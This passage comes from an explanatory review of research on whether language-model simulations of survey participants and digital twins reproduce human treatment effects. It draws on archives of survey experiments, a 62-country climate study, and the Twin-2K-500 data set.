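A high correlation across an archive also doesn't show that a simulation can rank drafts of the same letter. Treatments in different experiments can differ greatly in strength, and a simulation can produce a high correlation just by separating the strong ones from the weak ones. Suppose three experiments each test two messages, with human effects of 20 and 18 points in the first, 10 and 8 in the second, and 1 and −1 in the third. If the simulated effects are 36 and 40, 16 and 20, and −2 and 2, the simulation picks the wrong message every time, yet the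 correlation across all six effects is 0.97. A ministry choosing among three drafts needs the ranking within one experiment to be right. The megastudies are closer to its situation than the 70 surveys are, so their lower correlations are probably the better guide.

Some harmful uses also require only a correct ranking. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most damaging of an existing set. For this purpose, it would hardly matter if the model predicted every effect to be twice its true size.

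### Close to the human effect, or just close to zero?

Many effects in survey experiments are close to zero, and matching a near-zero effect is weak evidence that a simulation works. Shao and colleagues checked for this problem in the predictions that Ashokkumar's team released. For 156 comparisons where the original researchers had stated a hypothesis, they tested whether one could conclude, with some statistical confidence, that GPT-4's effect was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect.

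GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 studies. A rule that always predicts no effect would also have passed on 42 of those 58, or 72%. Even a perfect simulation with as much noise as GPT-4 would have shared about half of its passes with this rule, but GPT-4's share was clearly higher.

On the remaining 16 comparisons, GPT-4 passed and the prediction of zero did not. Shao and colleagues calculate that a model whose answers varied at random, regardless of treatment, would have produced only 1.6 such cases on average, so GPT-4 did pick up something real about how people respond. Sixteen out of 156 is much less impressive than a correlation of 0.85, but the two results are compatible because the doubling does not lower the correlation, while it counts as an error in the test of closeness. Some of the 98 failures might have become passes if Shao and colleagues had first divided the predictions by a common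 factor.

### 156 studies from psychology and management

The other archive contains 156 studies from leading social science journals. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) simulated them with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. *Nature Computational Science* published the work in August 2025 (Tsinghua SEM, 2025). The experiments are scenario-based: participants read about a situation and report how they would react. This format suits a language model because it can receive the same text as the human participants.

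Cui and colleagues mainly counted replications. They counted a main effect, such as the effect of the council's letter on residents in general, as replicated if the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one and was statistically significant. The three models replicated 73% to 81% of the main effects. A failure to replicate doesn't always mean the model was wrong, since some of the original findings may have been due to chance.

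The rate for interactions was only 46–63%. An interaction is a difference between two treatment effects. If the letter moves young residents by 10 points and older ones by 2, the interaction between letter and age is 8 points. The bias in a simulated interaction is

(B₁ − B₀ among the young) − (B₁ − B₀ among the old).

A bias that differs between arms but is the same for both age groups therefore cancels in the interaction, just as a constant bias cancels in a main effect. Simulations did worse on interactions than on main effects, although this cancellation alone might lead us to expect the opposite. This suggests that the error in the effect often differs between the groups or situations a study compares. Part of the gap probably comes from the original studies, though. With two equally large groups and the same number of participants, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard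 error of a main effect, so more of the published interactions may have been false.

Human and simulated effect sizes also agreed less closely in the psychology and management studies than in the American surveys. Hullman and colleagues compare the two archives and give correlations of roughly 0.5 for the studies and 0.85 for the surveys. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a correlation of 0.5 means that the simulation ranks two out of three pairs of effects correctly.

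Cui and colleagues measured effects by Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation between treatment and response, and found that the simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. Like other standardised effects, Fisher's z is too high when simulated answers vary too little, even if the raw difference is right. If the simulated standard deviation were half the human one, that alone would roughly double the effect. Anyone interested in points on the original scale should therefore compare the standard deviations before dividing the simulated effects by two or three.

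### Race, gender and ethics

Cui and colleagues found significantly lower replication rates for studies on socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. We would expect this if developers have trained their models to avoid prejudiced answers. Many of these experiments vary the sensitive attribute as the treatment.

Suppose real participants rate the same job application with a man's name in one arm and a woman's name in the other, and give the man 60 out of 100 and the woman 54. A model that has learned not to discriminate might give both of them 65. Its level bias is then 5 points for the man and 11 for the woman, and the simulated effect is zero instead of 6. The training that causes the error acts on the feature that differs between the arms, so the error is unlikely to cancel when one arm is subtracted from the other. Unfortunately, the simulation would also make it look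 as if a form of discrimination had disappeared.

### When people show no effect

Cui and colleagues also found that the models produced a significant effect in 68–83% of the studies in which the human participants had shown none.

Null results are a sharp test of the cancellation argument. If the human effect is exactly zero, the simulated effect equals B₁ − B₀, which is zero under either a constant bias or a slope error. A simulated effect that is reliably different from zero must therefore have another cause, and multiplying all the effects by a common factor cannot remove it. Null results can also reveal a fixed amount added to every effect, which a correlation across treatments cannot detect.

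Real null results are harder to interpret than this. A human effect that isn't significant may still differ from zero, and significance is easy to reach in a simulation because it depends on the number of simulated participants and how much their answers vary. With 200 residents per arm and a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the letter's effect is 2 points, so a true effect of 1 point would usually be recorded as a null. If the simulation doubles the effect to 2 points and halves the standard deviation to 10, still with 200 participants per arm, the standard error falls to 1 point and the simulated effect is just large enough to be significant. With 20,000 simulated participants per arm, a difference of 0.2 points on the 100-point scale would be enough.

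Cui and colleagues acknowledge that cleaner data may explain part of their result, because the simulated estimates had narrower confidence intervals. The 68–83% figure is therefore not the share of treatments for which the bias differs between arms by an amount that matters. Finding that share would require checking whether the sizes of the simulated effects fall outside the range that the human data allow.

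Even so, significance in a simulation is a poor guide to which ideas will work. The models found a significant effect in about three quarters of cases, whether or not people showed one. If a laboratory simulated 100 ideas, half of which would work on people, it would get significant results for about 38 of the ideas that work and about 38 of those that don't, so a significant result would leave the odds roughly unchanged. This comparison slightly understates the models' performance, because an effect had to have the right direction to count as replicated, while a false positive could go either way. Direction is still the more useful output, because if a treatment does have an effect on people, the simulation will probably show which way it goes.

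### Newer models

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) repeats the protocol of Cui and colleagues on 15 studies with newer systems. It compares Chiron, a model built to predict human behaviour, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6 and three frontier models. Each model simulated 4,277 participants across 45 experimental conditions.

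The stronger general-purpose models did worse on effect size. The paper measures this by Cohen's d, the difference in mean response between two arms divided by the standard deviation of the responses. The average error in d was 0.80 for Qwen3.6 and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the frontier models. By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect, so even the smallest of these average errors is the size of a large effect.

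Much of this may come from the denominator of d, the standard deviation. In one study, all three frontier models gave answers with no variation within a condition. If the simulated standard deviation is a tenth of the human one, d is ten times too large even when the raw difference is right. The retest is strong evidence that frontier models, prompted this way, produce simulated participants who answer almost identically, but weaker evidence that they exaggerate the raw difference between arms.

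Performance on null results did not improve. The four general-purpose models correctly found no effect in only 2 to 5 of the comparisons where people had shown none, while Chiron did so in 14. But Chiron also detected only 20 of the real effects, compared with 29 to 31 for the others, so part of its advantage on null results comes from finding fewer effects overall. Large samples can't be the main reason the models found effects where people hadn't shown any, because each condition had only about 95 simulated participants.

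Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, examined in more detail a single experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. The treatment group saw each headline labeled with an AI system's verdict, ranging from inaccurate to accurate. For every human rating, Hoq and Weninger prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, with the participant's political affiliation, the headline and any label.

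| | Variation in ratings due to labels | Gap between own side's and other side's headlines | Correlation with human changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 0.3% | 0.50 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.8% | about 0 | 0.72 |

All three models got the direction of the labels' overall effect right, and GPT-5.2 also came close to its size. Llama's standardised effect was about eight times too large, because the share of variation grows roughly with the square of the effect and Llama's share was 16.8% against 0.3%.

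The last column compares the change in rating for 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. Gemma's correlation is almost the same as GPT-5.2's, but Gemma's changes were too small, while GPT-5.2's were close to human size. The correlations alone would therefore give a researcher no reason to prefer either model. A single correction factor would not work for all three models either, because Llama's overall effect needs to be divided by about eight and Gemma's needs to be increased.

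A language model can also forecast an effect without simulating participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans economists had registered for their trials and asked for the expected effects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

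These forecasts were also close to the right scale. Vivalt fitted lines through the forecasts and results, and the slopes were 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for Anthropic's Fable 5, where 1 would be ideal. More capable models tended to do better, the opposite of what happened with simulated participants in the retest of Cui's protocol. The experiments are too different to compare cleanly, but direct forecasts might plausibly avoid the doubling because a forecaster can take into account that most interventions do little, while a simulated participant only reacts to the text it is given.

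### Had the models already read the results?

All of these comparisons use experiments with known results, and a model's training data may include those results. The model would then be reproducing a memorised effect rather than simulating it, and its accuracy would not show how well it performs on a new treatment. Hullman and colleagues list memorisation among the main threats to this kind of validation.

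To address this, Ashokkumar's team separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation remained high for these studies. Hewitt and colleagues report 0.90 in the working paper, no lower than for the whole archive. Several open-weight models also achieved high correlations. This is good evidence that GPT-4's performance is not explained by memory of the studies' results. It does not show that the model can predict the effects of treatments unlike anything it has read about, since an unpublished survey experiment may well resemble dozens of published ones.

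Cui's archive lacks this protection because it consists of articles from leading journals. Memorization may have raised the replication rates, but it doesn't explain the models' errors well. A model that had memorized the reported numbers would not have produced effects two to three times too large, and one that had memorized a null result would have reproduced it. If the models retained anything from the literature, it was more likely the general pattern that treatments usually work as the researchers hoped.

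Vivalt used only papers whose findings became public after the cutoff reported by each model's developer. She also asked the models to flag any results they recalled. They flagged none in the papers she kept but some in papers she had excluded because their findings were already public, so the question could catch leaks. To check whether a few leaked results accounted for the accuracy, she dropped the most accurately forecast papers step by step.

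Developers of fully open models release the training data, so researchers can search it. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) does this for OLMo 2. The study tests whether adding simulated participants from fine-tuned models improves on the human data alone in behavioural trials in Sweden and Ghana. OLMo 2's training data included the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one. The study detected no gain in the Ghanaian trial, whose results the model could not have seen in training.

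The paper also found another kind of leak. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on data from a pilot, the simulated effects followed whatever differences between arms the pilot happened to contain. A small pilot gives a noisy estimate of the effect, and a model that copies this estimate reproduces the noise, however many participants it simulates. The paper recommends that researchers register simulated effects before a trial begins, using models whose training data are known.

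## Climate messages in 62 countries: accurate responses and accurate effects compared

The two archives show how close simulated effects come to human ones, but a researcher planning a new study can't make that comparison in advance. She can check the simulated responses against a survey, and she would like to know whether a simulation that matches the survey will also get the effect right. In a paper that has also circulated as *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated responses and found almost no connection between them.

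### The experiment and its simulation

The human data come from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 interventions that experts had proposed for changing people's views and behaviour on climate change. Some were arguments, such as a message about the scientific consensus. Others described what people around the world are doing about the climate, or asked participants to imagine something, for example by writing a letter to a member of a future generation. The control group read a passage from a literary text. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which documents the data, reports 59,508 eligible participants in 63 countries. Li and Ji merged Taiwan with China, leaving 62.

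They used three outcomes. Participants rated four statements about climate change ("belief") and nine climate policies ("policy support") from 0 to 100. For the third outcome, they could work through up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page. Li and Ji rescaled the number of trees to 0–100.

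The interventions had little effect. The largest gains from any single intervention were 2.3 points in belief and 2.6 points in policy support. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

Li and Ji then simulated every participant with three small models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, self-rated social status, political orientation and estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. It also included the text of any intervention the person had received. Each profile therefore appeared only in the real person's arm of the experiment, and every simulated answer had a corresponding human answer.

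Li and Ji measured response error as the absolute difference between the two answers, averaged over people. They measured effect error as the absolute difference between the simulated and human treatment effects, averaged over all combinations of country and intervention.

### Nearly the same response error, twice the effect error

For comparison, Li and Ji trained simple regressions to predict the answers from the same profiles. The language models' errors in predicting responses were only 1.07 times as large as the regressions' errors, even though the language models had seen none of the participants' answers. The language models' errors in estimating treatment effects were 2.10 times as large, at roughly 9 points compared with just over 4.

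The errors varied a good deal by outcome. All figures below are points on the 0–100 scale, with the plain prompt.

| | Largest human gain | Level bias, three models | Response error, three models | GPT's effect error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | 2.3 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 16 to 18 | 12.5 |
| Policy support | 2.6 | −0.6 to 8.6 | 16 to 18 | 6.5 |
| Tree planting | none | −12.8 to 13.6 | 40 to 43 | 8.4 |

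GPT's effect estimates were least accurate for belief, even though all three models had the average level of belief right to within a point. This makes sense if the level bias in the table pools all 12 arms. GPT overstated the interventions' effects on belief by about 7 points on average. With one control arm and 11 treated arms, an overall bias near zero then implies that GPT's control arm was about 6 points too low and its treated arms were about 1 point too high.

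Such a gap is just as hard to see in the response error, because that error mostly reflects how much people with similar profiles differ. Suppose real answers scatter around the simulated ones with a standard deviation of 20 points and no bias. The average response error is then 16.0. If the simulation becomes 5 points too high in the treated arm only, the response error in that arm rises to 16.5, a change that is easy to miss. But the simulated treatment effect is now wrong by 5 points, about twice the effect of the best climate intervention.

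The regressions are an odd benchmark for effects, though. According to the methods section, Li and Ji trained a separate regression for each arm on 80% of its participants. Because these regressions were trained on treated people's answers, their effect estimates largely repeat the result of the human experiment. The supplement instead describes regressions trained on all arms together. A pooled regression without the arm as an input predicts nearly the same average in each arm, and so an effect of about zero, which is nearly right in this experiment. On either description, the regressions' low effect error doesn't mean they could forecast the effect of an untried intervention.

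Noise in the human data also contributes to every effect error. A typical country had about 600 participants, or 50 per arm. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimated human effect has a standard error of 5 points, and even a perfect prediction of the true effect would miss the measured one by about 4 points on average. This is close to the regressions' total error, so the ratio of 2.10 may well understate how much worse the language models were.

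Li and Ji sorted the interventions into three kinds and averaged GPT's signed errors within each kind, which largely cancels out noise. GPT overstated the effect on belief by 10.1 points for the imagination exercises, 8.1 for the arguments and 3.3 for the appeals to norms and group values. For policy support, the figures were 6.2, 5.5 and 3.8. No intervention moved people by more than 2.3 points on belief or 2.6 on policy support, so always predicting no effect would have been closer in all six cases. For the imagination exercises, the simulated effect on belief was at least five times the human one, compared with about twice in the American surveys.

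Li and Ji suggest that the imagination exercises are hard to simulate because the text is only a cue. Writing a letter to a future generation works, if it works, through what the writer thinks and feels, little of which is written down, whereas an argument persuades through its text. This seems to me a plausible explanation of why the simulation did better on the arguments than on the exercises, but it doesn't explain why it was off by 8 points on the arguments.

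### Countries and groups

Accurate simulated responses in a country did little to show whether the simulated effects there could be trusted. Across the 62 countries, the rank correlation between response error and effect error was 0.10, where 1 would mean that both errors ranked the countries in the same order. For GPT, the ten countries with the lowest response errors and the ten with the lowest effect errors had only Saudi Arabia and Venezuela in common, close to the average of 1.6 shared countries expected if both lists were drawn at random.

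Random error makes this result somewhat less certain. Venezuela had 110 participants, about nine per arm, so its place on the second list may be due to chance. Such error also pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlation could be stronger than 0.10. Even so, with samples of this size, nobody could use it to identify the countries where the simulated effects are accurate.

The models sometimes simulated a social group's responses more accurately than another's but estimated treatment effects for that group less accurately. Gemini and Claude simulated the responses of people with high social status more accurately than those of people with low status, by 1.4 and 1.2 points respectively, but their effect errors were 1.6 and 3.9 points larger for the high-status group. But when participants were grouped by political orientation, Claude did worse on right-leaning participants by both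 measures, and its effect error was 9.4 points larger for them than for left-leaning ones.

*Wrong Together* (2026) found that subtracting one country's simulated result from another's cancels the part of the simulation's error that all countries share. The climate results concern the error that remains.

### Choosing a prompt on the control group

Researchers usually try several prompts and keep the one that produces the most realistic answers, typically judged against an ordinary survey. Li and Ji followed this procedure and then checked how it changed the simulated treatment effects.

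The researchers first used 5,093 participants from the control group to test five additions to the plain prompt: similar people's answers, facts about the country, national statistics for the outcome, an instruction to reason step by step, and a form of reasoning based on psychological theory. They kept the two additions with the lowest response error.

One was a few-shot prompt, which gave the model six real participants who resembled the target person, along with their answers, as examples. The other was based on value-belief-norm theory, which holds that people act for the environment when their values make them aware of the consequences and give them a sense of obligation. The model first inferred these attitudes from the person's profile and then used them to answer the questions.

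Both prompts reduced the response error in the full experiment by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The few-shot prompt fitted best overall and raised the correlation between the simulated and real rankings of countries from about 0.39 to 0.65, so a researcher with only survey data would have chosen it.

It made the effect estimates worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Errors grew most for tree planting, where Claude's effect error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points and Gemini's from 16.4 to 36.7. An error of 44 points is about three and a half trees out of eight, in an experiment where no intervention got people to plant more. The theory-based prompt improved the effect estimates in eight of the nine combinations. GPT's effect error fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points for belief and from 6.5 to 3.5 for policy support. The one exception was GPT's error for tree planting, which rose slightly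 from 8.4 to 8.7.

The few-shot result is even more surprising because the six examples came from the same arm as the target person. In the treated arms, the prompt contained answers from people who had received the intervention, yet the estimated effects still became less accurate. Researchers also couldn't use this prompt to forecast the effects of a new message, because they would not yet have answers from people who had received it.

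Control-group data can't reveal any of this, because they show the level bias in only one arm. The council's letter, for example, raises residents' support by 6 points. Suppose the plain prompt overstates support by 15 points in both arms, so the simulated effect is correct. A new prompt reduces the bias to 2 points in the control arm and 9 in the letter arm. The responses are now more accurate in both arms, but the simulated effect has risen from 6 points to 13. Another prompt might raise the bias to 20 points in both arms. The council would reject that prompt based on the control data, even though its simulated effect is correct.

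Selecting prompts by their accuracy in the control group therefore does not show which ones will estimate effects accurately, though it does not systematically favor worse ones either. In this case it selected one prompt that improved the effect estimates and one that worsened them. The response errors also gave little sign that the choice of prompt mattered much, since it accounted for less than 1% of their variation. The prompt and its interaction with the outcome accounted for 24% to 65% of the variation in effect error, depending on the model.

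The errors of 3.9 and 3.5 points with theory-based reasoning are about what always predicting zero would achieve, given the noise in the human data, so they don't establish that it is the right prompt for estimating effects. The prompt may have helped mainly by tying each answer more closely to the profile, which leaves less room for the message to change it. That reduces error when the true effects are tiny and the simulated ones are far too large, but it could just as easily hide the effect of an intervention that works.

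### Attitudes and behaviour

Other tests have found models better at simulating attitudes than behaviour. *SimBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, reports that models did best on stated opinions and self-assessments and worse on choices, such as those between gambles. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), simulations scored 65.9 out of 100 on attitudes to online security and privacy and 56.1 on behaviour. Both papers compare responses, so they provide little evidence about treatment effects.

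In the climate experiment, the difference in effect error between outcomes depended on the prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT's effect error was larger for belief than for tree planting. The theory-based prompt reduced the errors for belief and policy support but not GPT's error for tree planting, and the few-shot prompt increased error most for tree planting.

The simulated people's beliefs and behaviour were also too consistent with each other. Among the human participants, belief in climate change and the number of trees planted had a correlation of only 0.11, since many people who worry about the climate don't want to spend time searching for even digits. In GPT's simulation, the correlation was 0.39 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with the few-shot prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one. The correlation between effects on belief and effects on tree planting was −0.03 for people and 0.82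 for GPT with the theory-based prompt. The theory-based prompt, which most improved the simulated effects on attitudes, therefore made the link between attitudes and behaviour least realistic.

Li and Ji attribute this to the models' training text, in which people usually act for reasons and explain them. People who meant to plant trees but then closed the browser rarely write about it.

The human experiment suggests a further cause. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and Vlasceanu and colleagues think participants had limited time. When they adjusted for the time spent, five of the interventions appeared to increase tree planting, though this analysis was exploratory. Simulated participants don't lose time to a long intervention. Unless the model infers from the prompt that a longer intervention leaves people less time for tree planting, this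 effect is missing from the treated arm and the bias differs between arms.

### Rewritten messages

The models may respond to any mention of climate change, whatever the message argues. This is possible because simulated controls received no text, while human controls had something to read. Li and Ji tested this possibility by rewriting three interventions for GPT. One version only paraphrased the original, another removed the persuasive content, and a third reversed the argument. In the reversed message about social norms, for example, fewer people than before were changing their lifestyles.

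The simulated attitudes depended on the argument. Removing the persuasive content from the message on scientific consensus made its simulated effect smaller and reduced GPT's overestimate by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support. The same change to the social norms message reduced the overestimates by 2.3 and 1.8 points. For an exercise in imagining one's life in 2030, the reductions were only 1.2 and 0.3 points, so most of that error must come from something other than the persuasive wording. Estimates for tree planting did not change in a coherent way when the persuasive content was removed.

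Li and Ji also tried to correct the behaviour estimates by giving GPT extra instructions. Telling it to infer attitudes and behaviour separately made no consistent difference. Telling it that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes reduced the error for the consensus message from 1.36 to 1.20 points, but raised the error for the 2030 exercise from 0.24 to 0.88 by turning an overestimate into an underestimate. The second instruction is sound as a generalisation about people, but it doesn't give the size of the effect, and GPT had no other information about how far to adjust.

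### Other experiments and newer models

Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two more climate experiments. One tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation in 12 countries, and the other tested two messages about the scientific consensus, in 27 countries. The prompt with the lowest response error did not have the lowest effect error in either experiment, and countries with more accurate responses did not consistently have more accurate effects.

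The comparison with regressions held up less well. In the 12-country experiment, the language models had larger errors than the regressions on both responses and effects. In the 27-country experiment, they did about as well on both. The finding that one kind of accuracy is a poor guide to the other is therefore better supported than the finding that language models are twice as bad at effects.

All three experiments are about climate change, where views are familiar and often settled, and most of their effects are small. A simulation might track larger effects better. The models are also small and, by late 2026, old. Larger models could do better, but this is uncertain because stronger general-purpose models exaggerated standardised effects more in the retest of the psychology and management studies.

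Newer models still predict responses inaccurately. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines. On whether vaccines are safe, GPT's average was 0.67 points too favourable on a five-point scale and Claude's was 0.56 points too sceptical. On federal oversight of vaccine safety, writing the prompt as a formal survey record improved Claude's average agreement with individual respondents but moved its overall distribution of answers further from the real one. The other two models did not show this conflict. The prompt that best fits the responses can therefore depend on the measure of fit, even before treatment effects are considered.

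### Hundreds of defensible settings

The prompt is only one of the choices a researcher makes. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at Bern and Oxford, combined nine models with different temperatures or amounts of reasoning, three levels of personal detail in the prompt, and three ways of presenting the questions (all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time). The result was 252 combinations, most of which a researcher could defend in a paper.

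Cummins simulated the same 85 people with each setting and calculated the correlation between their belief that the world is just and their gut preference between white and Black Americans. The correlation was 0.26 in the human data but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations, so a researcher could have obtained a positive, negative or zero correlation by choosing the setting. The most accurate setting, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but lowering the temperature to 0.5 gave 0.00 and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18.

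Settings that did well on one measure again did not reliably do well on another. Those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation. Cummins also reran part of the original silicon sampling study by Argyle and colleagues, which had compared the pattern of associations among survey answers in real and simulated data. The original study found an agreement of 0.72. In the rerun, agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 of 66 settings that produced enough usable answers. The best of these settings had been among the weaker ones at recovering the correlation in the first study.

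These are correlations between answers, not treatment effects, and 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins split the human participants in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, the typical error was 0.24, only slightly lower than the simulations' 0.26. But differences in who was sampled can't explain the spread between settings, since every setting simulated the same 85 people.

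One remedy, which Cummins also tried, is to choose the setting on some of the human data and test it on the rest. In the first study, the chosen setting missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.381 in the other half. In the rerun of Argyle's study, which had 500 people, the chosen setting's agreement with the human data fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. This method can therefore work if the data used to choose the setting include enough people. A researcher choosing a setting to estimate a treatment effect would need enough people in both arms.

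## Digital twins of two thousand Americans: errors measured person by person

Li and Ji described each participant to the model in about eight facts, and people who share those facts can still give very different answers. Digital twins draw on far more detail about each person. Each twin also has a human counterpart, so researchers can compare their answers one by one. This lets them observe the person-specific bias in Perkowski's model directly and check whether it is the same in every arm.

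### Building a twin from 500 answers

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, a public data set from Columbia University. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered four surveys that took almost two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning, and economic preferences such as how to split money with a stranger. They also completed a pricing survey and 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment.

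The researchers put each person's questions and answers into the prompt as a long text, and GPT-4.1-mini answered new questions as that person. They left out the pricing survey and the classic experiments so that they could test the twins on them. Participants repeated both in the final survey, in the same arms as before, which showed how consistently people answer.

Toubia and colleagues score the match between two answers as 100% minus the distance between them, measured as a share of the response scale. People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers, and the twins scored 71.7%, or 88% of the human figure. But random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% of the human figure, so the twins beat random guessing by a little over half as much as people did.

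### About half of the classic effects

In 11 of the classic experiments, each participant saw only one arm. The human participants reproduced ten of the published effects, and the twins reproduced five of those ten. Like people, the twins were more willing to gamble when the same outcomes were worded as losses rather than gains. They were also more willing to ban a German car in America than an American car in Germany.

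A sixth effect, anchoring, appeared in one of two questions. Mentioning a high or low number first shifted the twins' estimates of the height of the tallest redwood, but not of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The anchor could have little effect on the second question because 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, compared with about 10% of people.

In two of the four complete failures, the twins' responses were at the wrong level, which left little or no room for an effect. In a choice between lotteries, every twin took the safer option in both arms, while people were split and chose differently depending on the arm. Every twin also approved of a doctor's decision to operate, whether the operation had succeeded or failed. A lack of room can't explain the sunk cost experiment, where the twins' effect went in the opposite direction to people's.

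The other five experiments were within-subject (each person answered every question). The twins reproduced two of them, but three of the five test a level rather than a difference. For example, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of the twins did.

GPT-4.1-mini has probably read about most of these experiments, so even the successes are weak evidence about new ones.

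### Wrong levels and too little spread in 19 new studies

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants back for 19 preregistered studies, many with new materials, and 1,784 took part. Each participant's twin, now running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions in the same experimental arm. The studies had 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news story and interest in a job.

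The average twin response differed from the average human response by 0.35 human standard deviations. The gap was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes (64%) after a strict correction for the number of tests. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the averages roughly as well as the twins did. For 154 outcomes, the twins' answers also varied less than people's, which would inflate standardised effects even if the raw effects were correct.

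Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and her twin's averaged only 0.20. The team tried models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey, but the highest correlation was still just 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero.

### Richer profiles mostly improve the ordering

The team also tested how much the 500 answers added.

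| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with human answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Full profile | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Going from 14 facts to the full profile raised the correlation by about a third but left accuracy almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins with full profiles might answer 3 and 5. The full profiles put the two people in the right order, but each twin is still one point off. The twins' average also gets worse, rising from the correct 3 to 4.

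A profile mainly describes how one person differs from others. The model has to supply most of the information about how people in general would answer a new question, so if its answers average a point too high, adding personal detail to every prompt won't necessarily lower the average.

The profiles also contain limited information about the new answers. The team trained a conventional machine-learning model on the full profiles and new answers of up to 650 participants, then predicted everyone else's answers. The correlation between predicted and actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as this model when it was trained on 180 people.

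None of this rules out accurate treatment effects, because errors that are the same in both arms still cancel.

### Which of the five distortions could cancel?

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation: twins stay too close to the answer the model gives without any profile. In fact, they were closer to that generic answer than to their own human's. Suppose a twin's answer is a weighted average of the person's answer and the generic one, with weight w on the generic one. Then

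simulated effect = (1 − w) × human effect + w × generic effect.

The bias therefore cancels only if the generic model already responds to the treatment as people do on average.

The second distortion is stereotyping. In a study of hidden charges such as hotel resort fees, each step towards conservatism on a five-point scale lowered people's support for regulation by 0.44 points and their twins' by 0.97. This exaggeration could cancel out of the estimated treatment effect when the treatment has nothing to do with politics, because a conservative's twin would show too little support for regulation in both arms. It probably wouldn't cancel if the treatment were an endorsement by a party leader.

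Third, the twins represented some groups less accurately, including people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. These errors would also cancel if they were the same in each arm, but a group's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they are.

The fourth distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins correctly identified the purpose of hidden charges 99.9% of the time, compared with 52% for people. This extra knowledge may not matter when the treatment is unrelated to it, but the twins would learn almost nothing from a leaflet explaining the charges. Treatments that exploit errors in reasoning are also a problem. The human participants showed the attraction effect, in which people are more likely to choose a product when a clearly inferior version of it is also available, but their twins did not.

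Finally, the twins had ideological biases. Their answers showed more trust in other people, more support for regulating fees, and more comfort with technology than those of the people they simulated. In an experiment on charity appeals, the bias toward technology might cancel out when the arms are compared, but not if only one arm mentions a new technology.

### A direct test with hiring algorithms

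One of the 19 studies tests the cancellation argument in this situation. Perkowski co-authored the paper, and the study states his condition.

In this study, 999 people each read four job adverts. Two adverts, chosen at random, said that an algorithm would screen the applicants, and the other two said that people would. Participants and their twins then rated eight statements about each job from 1 to 7. The table shows the twins' level bias in each arm and the effect of using an algorithm.

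| Statement about the job | Bias, human screening | Bias, algorithm | Human effect | Twin effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I would apply | +0.13 | +0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| I would be hired | +0.73 | +0.79 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| The decision will be timely | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Communication will be clear | −0.22 | +0.02 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
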